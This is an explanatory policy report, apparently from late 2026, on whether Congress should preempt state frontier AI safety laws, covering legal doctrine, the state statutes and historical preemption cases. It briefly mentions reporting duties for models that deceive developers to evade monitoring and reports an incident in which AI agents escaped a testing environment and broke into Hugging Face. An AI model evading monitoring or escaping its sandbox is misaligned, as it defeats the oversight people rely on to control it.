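# What past federal preemption fights predict for state AI safety laws

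## What federal preemption is and which state AI laws it would reach

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The states and the federal government both regulate business, and the Constitution gives federal law priority where their rules conflict. This matters for artificial intelligence because states acted before Congress did. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, while members of Congress, the White House and AI companies have tried to override state AI laws. Congress has overridden state rules many times, including on cigarettes, cars and pesticides. Those cases offer some evidence on whether preemption tends to raise safety standards, lower them or freeze them.

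### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal statutes part of "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds every state judge to them, even when state law conflicts with them. Schweitzer (2011), in *The Law of Preemption*, a manual for state attorneys general, traces the doctrine to an 1824 steamboat case. New York had granted Ogden a steamboat monopoly, his rival Gibbons held a federal license for the same waters, and the Supreme Court ruled for Gibbons. Congress can override state law only where it has authority to legislate, but since the 1930s that authority has grown to cover nearly every part of the economy.

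Congress sometimes writes the override into the statute, which is called express preemption. A 1994 federal law, for example, bars states from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service of any motor carrier." Schweitzer cites one count of 355 federal statutes with such clauses. When a statute has one, a court has to decide only how far the clause extends.

Implied preemption does not require a preemption clause, and courts infer it in three situations. Impossibility preemption applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law. For example, federal law requires time-and-a-half pay for overtime, so a state could not order employers to pay the ordinary hourly wage instead. Obstacle preemption applies when a company could obey both laws, but the state law would frustrate a federal purpose. A state-law duty to install airbags, for instance, would have removed the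 choice among restraint systems that a federal rule gave carmakers. Field preemption applies when federal law regulates a subject so completely that it leaves no room for state regulation, as in nuclear safety.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Preemption can leave states much or little room to regulate, depending on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If that rule were a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, Illinois could still require a report within 24 hours. A state that allowed 15 days could keep its law, but companies would have to meet the 72-hour federal deadline. If the rule were a ceiling, which states may neither exceed nor vary, the 24-hour law would be preempted, and a state law with the same 72-hour deadline but a different reporting form might be too.

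If a state had the 72-hour rule and Congress passed a five-year moratorium (a ban on state regulation for a set period), the state could not enforce its deadline during those five years. If Congress replaced the state deadline with a federal one, the moratorium would work like a ceiling that expires after five years. Otherwise, companies would not have to report to anyone until the moratorium ended.

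In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed a century of new technologies, from aviation to genetically modified food, and found that Congress has typically replaced the state rules it removed. They also read Supreme Court precedent as forbidding Congress to bar state lawmaking in a field unless it also regulates private conduct in that field.

### Savings clauses and lawsuits

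A federal statute that preempts state law often contains a savings clause, which preserves named state laws or lawsuits. Congress could impose the 72-hour ceiling and add that nothing in the statute affects an injured person's right to sue. The deadline would then be the same in every state, but a jury could still find a company negligent for waiting 70 hours while people were getting hurt.

Such a lawsuit can work as a safety rule even though no legislature wrote one. A carmaker that has to pay damages because a car lacked an airbag has a reason to put airbags in its next cars. Because it sells the same model in every state, a verdict in one state can change the product in all of them. A failure-to-warn claim, which seeks damages because a product lacked a needed warning, gives companies the same kind of reason to change their labels.

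Some plaintiffs have lost because courts treated their damages claims as state-law duties. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court treated the damages claim as a duty to install airbags and held that this duty obstructed the federal plan for a mix of safety devices. A savings clause did not save the claim. As Schweitzer explains, the Court held that such a clause can protect a state law from express preemption and still leave it open to implied preemption, so the words "nothing in this Act affects" protect state law less than they seem to.

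Small differences in federal law can decide whether a lawsuit survives. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the maker of a brand-name drug argued that it could not strengthen its warning label without breaking federal law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3 because the company could have revised the label first and sought approval from the Food and Drug Administration afterwards. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), makers of generic drugs won on the same argument because federal law did not let them change their labels on their own. A patient's right to sue over a weak warning could therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic.

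### What the state AI laws require

The California, New York and Illinois laws are similar. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), regard them as a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer." In New York and Illinois, this is a company that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, gives the same revenue figure for California.

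Each law centers on a document called the frontier AI framework, in which the developer describes how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes when a model crosses a threshold, and how it guards against theft of the model. The developer must publish the framework and follow it. None of the three laws lets the state forbid a release because officials consider a model too dangerous. The state instead holds the developer to its own framework. In New York and Illinois, a developer that departs from its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

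The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The list of incidents that a company must report is also narrow. A company must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It must report a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and materially increases catastrophic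 risk.

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a predecessor, SB 1047. Besides the framework, it requires yearly updates, protection for whistleblowers and reports to the state on catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). Those reports cover models that a company uses only internally, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. There is still little evidence on how the law works, and the first official account of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's list of required agency reports.

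New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, then signed a negotiated replacement on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill that Fu and Phillips-Robins described in September 2025 would have barred releases that posed "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents. The final version relies instead on disclosure and reporting. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier one for large developers. Those developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the program's running costs.

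Illinois went furthest with SB 315, the first state law to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that he did so despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws on AI developers. The auditor must see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer or take a fee that depends on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The act also preempts local rules by making the regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power, so cities such as Chicago cannot add their own.

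Colorado has a different kind of law, which covers the use of automated systems in decisions about people. It differs greatly from the better-known 2024 Colorado AI Act, which would have required impact assessments and made developers liable if they failed to take reasonable care against discrimination. That act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original start date, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported. Under the new law, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must document their systems for the businesses that deploy them. Those businesses must notify consumers, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and offer human review on request. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*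 that many of the industries most likely to use such systems are exempt.

| Law | Whom it covers | Deadline for incident reports | Start date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 1, 2026 | Counsel Stack |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate; Davis Polk |
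| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of systems that influence decisions on jobs, housing, credit, insurance and similar matters | None | January 1, 2027 | Colorado General Assembly |

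In December 2026, only California's law is in force. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI might delay the Colorado law's effective date.

None of the New York, Illinois and Colorado laws creates a new right for individuals to sue, but the New York and Illinois laws preserve the rights and remedies people already have under other law. Those clauses keep the two state laws from displacing ordinary damages suits, but Congress could still preempt those suits.

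The New York and Illinois laws also allow the state to defer to federal rules. Each state can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and a company that meets that rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require comparable independent audits. Both legislatures were evidently willing to accept a single national rule if it was about as demanding as their own.

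The wording of a federal statute would determine which of the four laws it reaches. A clause limited to the development of frontier models would displace the three safety laws and leave most of Colorado's in place, while a clause covering "artificial intelligence systems" could displace all four. Without such a statute, the laws mostly stand. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares several countries' rules and concludes that generally only Congress can displace state AI laws, and that a December 2025 executive order did not change this.

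### Three measures for comparing the histories

Tobacco, vehicles, data privacy and pesticide labels have little in common, so this report compares the preemption fights over them using the same three measures.

- **The strictest state rule before preemption** is the most demanding rule that any state had enacted, whether or not it had taken effect. For frontier AI today that would be the Illinois audit, which no company has to commission before 2028.
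- **The rule that bound most of the country afterwards** may be a federal regulation, the threat of lawsuits, or nothing.
- **The years until the next tightening** run from the date of preemption to the first binding change that made the rule stricter for most of the country. Where no such change has come, the count is still running.

The fight over labeling genetically modified food shows why the first two measures should be considered together. Vermont passed a labeling requirement in 2014, and Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that Congress replaced it with a far weaker federal standard less than a month after it took effect. No other state had a labeling requirement in force. Preemption therefore lowered the standard in Vermont but raised it slightly in the other 49 states, and looking at only one of these effects would give a misleading picture of whether regulation lost or gained. The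 third measure accounts for time, because a national rule that begins as an improvement can stay unchanged for decades while states have no power to go beyond it.

Once Congress preempts state laws, nobody can observe what the states would have done otherwise, and they might not have kept tightening their rules. Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI act in May 2026, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. If Congress had preempted state AI laws that April, people would have blamed federal law for ending a strict rule. Federal pressure may have played a part in the replacement, however, because the act had by then become what EPIC calls a prime target for the Trump administration.

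The cases are also subject to selection bias. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress tends to override state laws once conflicting ones have begun to multiply and an industry fears many state rules more than one federal rule. Fields with preemption therefore differ from fields without it before any statute passes, and four cases are too few to correct for the difference. The measures can show what followed preemption and how long it lasted, but whether preemption was the cause is a matter of judgment. That judgment is firmest where a state kept its power and can serve as a comparison, as California did when Congress overrode other states' vehicle emission rules in 1967.

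Congress has so far not overridden state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict them. Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. None had become law and none would override stronger state laws, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026).

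## The case for one national AI rule

Supporters of preemption want Congress to replace state AI laws with a single federal rule. They include the White House, the US Chamber of Commerce, technology trade groups and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who released a draft of such a rule in June 2026. They disagree about how strict the rule should be, but their argument has the same steps:

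1. Developers sell the same AI models in every state, so AI is a national market.
2. State rules that differ from one another raise costs without making anyone safer.
3. Companies that sell nationwide have to follow the strictest large state, so California or New York can end up setting policy for the whole country.
4. The federal government knows more than the states do about security risks.
5. A single federal rule would therefore keep people at least as safe, at a lower cost.

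### A national market

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications." In *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that a state may regulate how its schools or police use AI but should leave the building of models to federal law, just as states make cyclists wear helmets but do not regulate the design of bicycles.

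Fu and Phillips-Robins found in their review for the Carnegie Endowment that differing state laws have rarely been enough to justify preemption. The industry also had to be one in which economies of scale outweighed the benefits of local choice. Frontier models probably meet this condition, since a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and sells it everywhere. The case for preemption is weaker when a landlord or an insurer uses AI to make decisions about people in one state.

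Many supporters accept this distinction. The White House would let states keep their general laws against fraud, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The distinction makes the national-market argument stronger against the California, New York and Illinois laws than against Colorado's. But the White House would also stop states from "unduly" burdening the use of AI for anything a person could lawfully do without it. That proposal needs a justification other than the national-market argument.

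### Fifty rules or one state's rule

President Trump's December 2025 executive order describes state regulation as "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups (Federal Register, 2025). In April 2025, Obernolte had warned of "50 different standards for what constitutes safe and trustworthy deployment" (Nextgov/FCW, *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation*, 2025). Some supporters add that the patchwork helps China. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) contrasts it with China's single framework, but concedes that Beijing does not regulate lightly.

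Differing rules could also make people less safe. Researchers argued that inconsistent definitions in chatbot laws meant to protect children make compliance harder and draw companies' attention away from safeguards against documented risks, according to StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns*.

Domenic Powell, an administrative law fellow at the American Bar Association, thinks the chaos is "probably overstated." In The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism*, he grants that differences between states can add costs but describes how states reduce them. For example, bank supervisors from different states examine institutions jointly and share data, and the Uniform Law Commission writes model laws for legislatures to adopt. In *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies argues that state AI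 laws reflect what Americans broadly agree on.

The frontier laws fit Powell's description fairly well. A developer that reports ordinary incidents within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, also meets California's 15-day deadline. The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties excludes nearly every start-up, but the laws could still affect start-ups indirectly. Policy experts at Engine, a start-up lobbying group, told S&P Global that audit and transparency duties on foundation models would make it harder for start-ups to build their own products.

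Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about the largest states. "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation," he told a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025). States are supposed to be laboratories for competing policies, but if every national company follows California's rule, a state that prefers a lighter one cannot find out how it would work. Thierer also quoted Democratic governors who disliked the patchwork of state laws, including New York's Kathy Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act three months later.

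Thierer's point undercuts the complaint that companies face fifty different rules. If companies everywhere follow the strictest state, they face one rule, and the dispute is about who wrote it and how strict it is. Both complaints can be true only where state laws contradict each other. Castro imagines liberal and conservative legislatures passing opposite rules for what chatbots say about abortion or race. A company could not satisfy both with one product, and Congress would have a good reason to step in. The three frontier laws do not conflict in this way.

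### What the cost estimates measure

The added cost of differing state laws is the cost of obeying several of them minus the cost of obeying only the strictest. None of the estimates supporters cite measures this.

The Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group, studied Colorado's 2024 AI act, which the legislature has since replaced. It assumed the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries, including finance and healthcare, and used REMI, a commercial model of the economy, to estimate the effects. The model projected about 40,000 fewer jobs in Colorado in 2030 and nearly $7 billion less output. The institute chose 1 percent to illustrate a "minimal cost burden" and had not measured any company's costs.

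The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, then extended this work to the whole country, estimating losses of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030 (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025). The calculation applies Colorado's requirements in every state, so a federal law with the same requirements would cause the same losses, although Crenshaw and Richards attribute them to a patchwork of state laws.

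*$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) gives the largest figure, estimating that preemption would leave the federal government $600 billion better off over ten years. Its author, Trevor Wagener, is chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. About $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from higher tax receipts. Wagener based the tax figure on a forecast that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, and he credited the entire increase to preemption. That would make sense only if AI added nothing to growth while state laws remained in force.

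Two other figures also measure the cost of strict rules. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, estimates that stringent AI rules could cost Florida $38 billion a year in economic activity, whether Florida or other states wrote them. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That study examined regulation in the EU, where one AI law covers the whole bloc.

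Estimates of the work involved are more useful. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute reviews several in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). Economists commissioned by California to study its new privacy rules expected a business to spend 120 hours on risk assessments in the first year, which comes to $6,768 at an average of $56.40 an hour. Changes to automated decision systems would cost another $21,874 to $32,810. These sums matter to a small firm. Rinehart calls all such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and thinks these are too low, partly because many firms would have to hire outside consultants.

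Rinehart also covers a proposed federal rule, closer to the frontier laws, that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called that estimate far too low, and the highest figure Rinehart cites is $815,500 a year per company. That is still less than 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. Audits and safety testing would add to this, but the cost of reporting alone is a weak reason to override the frontier laws. Cost is a more serious problem with broad rules for every business that uses AI.

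### Security expertise in Washington

Thierer argues that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge AI safety. He would give the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Federal officials do have an advantage on some questions, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

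Federal agencies may lack the authority or staff to use that knowledge. Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University who favors federal preemption, admits in The Regulatory Review's *One In, Fifty Out* (2025) that it is hard to name an agency with authority to write comprehensive AI rules, and that recent staff cuts would make the work daunting. The White House opposes a new federal rulemaking body for AI and asks Congress to ensure that security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models.

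An expert agency can also use preemption badly. Powell recounts that before the 2008 financial crisis, the federal regulator of national banks stopped states from enforcing consumer protection laws against those banks. Lisa Madigan, a former Illinois attorney general, later told the official inquiry that the agency had been "lax in its efforts to protect consumers." Congress then limited the agency's power to preempt state law.

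Congress could address the shortage of expertise. Obernolte told MeriTalk that he planned to write CAISI into law, and Representative Scott Franklin has worked to secure more money for it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In the meantime, the frontier laws depend less on secret knowledge than Thierer's argument implies. They require companies to publish and follow safety plans, and Illinois leaves much of the checking to independent auditors.

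### Whether one rule would be as safe

The promise of equal or better safety depends on what the federal rule would require. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, make the most ambitious version of that promise in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they write. Their draft would make large developers publish and follow risk plans, report serious incidents and rely on independent audits, much as the Illinois law does. Someone in Ohio already gets some benefit from the Illinois law because developers sell the same models in both states. A federal rule would add federal enforcement and would not depend on a few state legislatures keeping their laws.

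Other supporters promise less. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard." In response to the worry that Congress would water down the rules, Castro writes, "Maybe the federal standard ends up stronger, maybe not." He thinks Congress should decide because, unlike the states, it weighs national security and competition with China. Someone could agree that Congress should decide and still expect its standard to be weaker on safety.

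In 2016, chemical companies accepted stricter federal regulation in return for freedom from inconsistent state rules. Pierce hopes AI companies will do the same, and thinks they might. He also insists that the federal government cannot preempt state rules "by doing nothing." Castro would let preemption come first, so that advocates of strict rules would have to negotiate in Congress instead of turning to the friendliest state. The drawback is that AI companies would already have freedom from inconsistent state rules, which the chemical companies got by accepting stricter federal regulation.

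### The driverless-car bills

Supporters cite driverless cars as an example of what happens when Congress fails to act. In the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Thierer and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law discuss two bills from 2017, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act. The bills would have created a federal framework for judging the safety of driverless cars and stopped states from regulating their design, construction or performance. Neither became law. More than 278,000 people died in traffic crashes from 2018 to 2024, and Frazier and Thierer believe that introducing driverless cars sooner and in more places would have saved many lives.

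They are right that self-driving cars can be much safer than human drivers. Waymo has found in its published safety analyses that its robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The bills could have saved far fewer than 278,000 lives, and Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that the bills would not have prevented every death. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so the toll is about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. If the bills had shifted 3 billion miles of driving, a thousandth of the annual total, to driverless cars, they would have prevented about 40 deaths, even if those cars had never killed anyone. The long-run benefit could be greater because, as Frazier and Thierer point out, the cars improve as more of them gather experience on the road.

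The bills also probably would not have sped up deployment very much. Frazier and Thierer themselves say that states and cities could have gone on regulating road safety mostly as before, and that the bills did not address the restrictive local rules that hold back the market. Even in Arizona, which placed few restrictions on driverless cars, Waymo did not open its fully driverless service to the general public until 2020. The technology was still immature when Congress was considering the bills, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

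State control of driverless cars has had drawbacks and benefits. Frazier and Thierer counted only 10 cities that had authorized the cars by April 2026, so people elsewhere were still waiting for a safer way to travel. But states could also act quickly when something went wrong. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, so California's decision affected passengers in other states. Thierer fears something similar will happen with AI, although in this case the company chose to extend the restriction.

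## The case against blocking state AI laws

Most state attorneys general, many state legislators, civil liberties groups and several AI safety groups oppose preemption. In November 2025, attorneys general of both parties from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories wrote to Congress opposing a ban on state AI laws, according to the signature list from their national association, NAAG (2025). They warned of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block* (2025). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that more than 200 lawmakers from 42 states signed a similar letter in June 2026, released by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

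Many of these opponents also want federal rules. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately, after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists their demands, which include federal oversight of safety testing, no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal protections.

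Opponents argue that preemption lowers standards at once by removing stricter state rules. They also argue that it freezes standards by ending state experiments that Congress would later have copied. These effects can occur separately. A federal ceiling as strict as the Illinois law would not lower standards, but it could freeze them because no state could improve on it. A two-year moratorium would lower standards, but states could resume experimenting when it ended.

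### Losing the stricter state rules

The claim that preemption would lower protections assumes that some states have stricter rules than Congress would adopt, that those rules change what companies do, and that preemption would remove them without an equal replacement. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes this case against the failed 2025 moratorium in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), writing that it "offered no federal protections in return." The privacy group EPIC called the White House's 2026 framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

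The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 contained federal safety rules, but opponents thought it gave up too much in exchange. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that it would largely prohibit states from regulating AI developers, whether through privacy, antidiscrimination or safety laws. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." A federal rule that is strict on the subjects it covers can still lower standards if it displaces state laws on subjects it leaves out. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights made this complaint about the draft, faulting it for omitting civil rights.

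Preemption might also weaken state laws that Congress meant to keep. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026), a letter from more than 130 groups, argues that companies would claim almost any state AI law regulates "development," the activity the draft put off limits to states. An attorney general with a small budget might then decide not to enforce a child safety law, even if a court would have upheld it. This is a prediction, and clear savings clauses would make it less likely.

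An opinion piece in Gulf Today argues, and Thierer complains, that large technology companies build to the strictest major state's standard and use it nationwide. If they do, preempting California's law would also remove a protection that people in other states now have.

Supporters of preemption reasonably reply that there is little to lose yet. Only California's frontier law is in force, so a federal rule modeled on the Illinois law would raise the legal standard in nearly every state. Opponents answer that a federal floor would achieve the same gain while letting states keep stricter rules. Ohio would get the federal protections, and Illinois could keep its audit. Alvarez points to the Clean Air Act, under which California has set vehicle standards stricter than the national ones.

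A floor protects safety better than an equally strict ceiling, but it gives up the uniformity that supporters of preemption want. It also requires someone to decide which state rules are stricter than the federal one. A state rule that demanded a more detailed incident report but allowed more time to file it would be hard to rank against the federal rule. Alvarez grants that small firms' worries about differing laws may have some basis. Six attorneys general think the problem is overstated, since states build on one another's laws, according to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025).

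### The 2004 bank rule

Mortgage lending provides the best measurements of what happens when the federal government frees companies from stricter state laws. In 1994, Congress restricted abusive terms on very expensive home loans, but it set the thresholds so high that the law covered only about 1 percent of subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers. North Carolina passed a broader law in 1999, and by January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had laws that went beyond the federal one. These laws typically restricted some combination of prepayment penalties (fees for paying off a loan early, which can trap borrowers in bad loans), large final balloon payments, and lending without checking that the borrower could repay.

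In January 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted a rule exempting those banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage terms. Federal supervision continued, but its standards were looser. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws, so economists could compare lenders in the same town that faced different rules.

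Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, studied about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and they adjusted for credit scores, home equity, local house prices and unemployment. They first compared national banks' loans in states with strong laws to those in other states. The odds of default on a fixed-rate refinancing loan were 35 percent lower in the states with strong laws before the rule, but only 14 percent lower afterwards.

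Some of that change could have come from a worsening market in those states. To remove that effect, Ding and colleagues divided the change at national banks by the change at independent mortgage companies, which had remained under state law. This left a 20 percent increase in the odds of default, which they attributed to preemption. An increase of that size would raise a 12 percent default rate to about 14 percent.

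The effect did not appear in all loans. For adjustable-rate refinancing loans, the increase was about 1 percent for loans made in 2004 and zero for later ones. Loans for buying a home did no worse at national banks than at the independent companies. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is because most state laws regulated refinancing more tightly than purchases, so preemption removed less regulation from purchase loans. That does not explain the results for adjustable-rate refinancing loans, which the state laws also covered.

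Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, used a larger sample of nearly 7 million loans and looked mainly at loan terms. They compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, so a local housing boom would affect both groups. In states with strong laws, national banks became about 15 percentage points more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty, a term found in about 30 percent of all the loans. National banks did not make more interest-only loans, which the state laws had never prohibited. This makes it more likely that the rule caused the increase in prepayment penalties, since a general willingness to take more risk would probably have increased both.

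The rule also seems to have affected lenders it did not cover. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors began offering more of the risky loans that state law still allowed, and those competitors' loans became about 3.5 percent more likely to default. This did not happen where national banks had little market power. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), keeps both main findings. If competition did worsen the independent companies' lending, the rule also affected Ding and colleagues' comparison group, and their 20 percent estimate is too low.

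Both studies cover only mortgages that lenders had bundled and sold to investors. Ding and colleagues also had to leave out loans that ended before December 2006, including the earliest foreclosures, and to assume that the gap between the two kinds of lender would otherwise have stayed constant. Columbia Law School's *National Banks Made Riskier Loans That Worsened Foreclosure Crisis, Study Shows* (2010) discloses that the school's program for state attorneys general, which is not a neutral party, paid for their work. An academic journal published a version of it in 2012. Di Maggio and colleagues could not see the fees on each loan, so they could not tell exactly which loans a state would have classed as high-cost. Some of their estimates also shrink under a stricter test. They found that the credit scores of national banks' borrowers fell by 41 points relative to those of other lenders'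 borrowers, but by only about 10 points when they also used states without strong laws as a comparison.

### How much of the mortgage crisis the rule explains

In 2010, Phil Angelides, who chaired the official inquiry into the financial crisis, told federal bank regulators, "You tied the hands of the states and then you sat on your hands" (Medill, 2010). John Dugan, the Comptroller of the Currency, replied that most of the bad loans came from lenders his rule did not cover. *Statement of John C. Dugan* (2010) reports that national banks made 10.6 percent of subprime loans and 12.1 percent of all non-prime loans in 2005–2007. Lenders under state authority made 72 percent of the non-prime loans. Twenty-two percent of national banks' loans entered foreclosure, compared with a market average of 25.7 percent.

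These figures are a strong argument against blaming the crisis on preemption. Even if the rule had raised foreclosures by a fifth on every non-prime loan that national banks made, which is more than Ding and colleagues found, the added foreclosures would account for less than 2 percent of all non-prime foreclosures on Dugan's figures. The true effect could be larger because the rule may have led national banks to make more loans and their competitors to make riskier ones. Di Maggio and Kermani estimate that in states with strong laws, the rule raised annual lending by 15 percent in counties where national banks were most prominent, compared with counties where they were least prominent. House prices and employment there rose with the lending and then fell by similar amounts.

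Dugan also argued that if preemption had been the cause, subprime lending would have moved to national banks. Some of it did. *Allowing national banks ignore state lending laws encouraged risky lending*, an analysis of federal data by the advocacy group Center for Responsible Lending, found that national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9 to 20 percent between 2004 and 2007 in states whose stricter laws had previously bound them. JPMorgan and HSBC switched to national charters in 2004. Another critic, in American Banker's *Dugan Is Wrong About Blame for Crisis*, points out that large federally regulated institutions supplied most of the money for risky loans. That is a criticism of federal supervision in general, because the 2004 rule covered loan terms, not who funded the loans.

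The rule therefore lowered lending standards at the banks it exempted, and probably at some of their competitors, but it was a small part of the crisis. State authority did not guarantee safety either, since states could have regulated the lenders that made most of the bad loans. Dugan proposed minimum federal standards for every mortgage lender.

Preempting the state frontier AI laws might have a smaller effect than preempting the state mortgage laws did. The mortgage laws banned or restricted particular loan terms, while the AI laws mostly require developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. The effect would also be harder to measure, because a federal AI statute would exempt every developer from the state laws at once, and researchers would have no developers still under those laws to compare them with.

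### Losing the experiments

The bank rule is weaker evidence that preemption freezes standards, because Congress reversed course six years later with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, though only after a financial crisis. In its report on the act, the Senate Banking Committee warned that by preempting state consumer laws, Congress would lose "an important source of information and reason to adjust standards over time," as Powell notes in The Regulatory Review.

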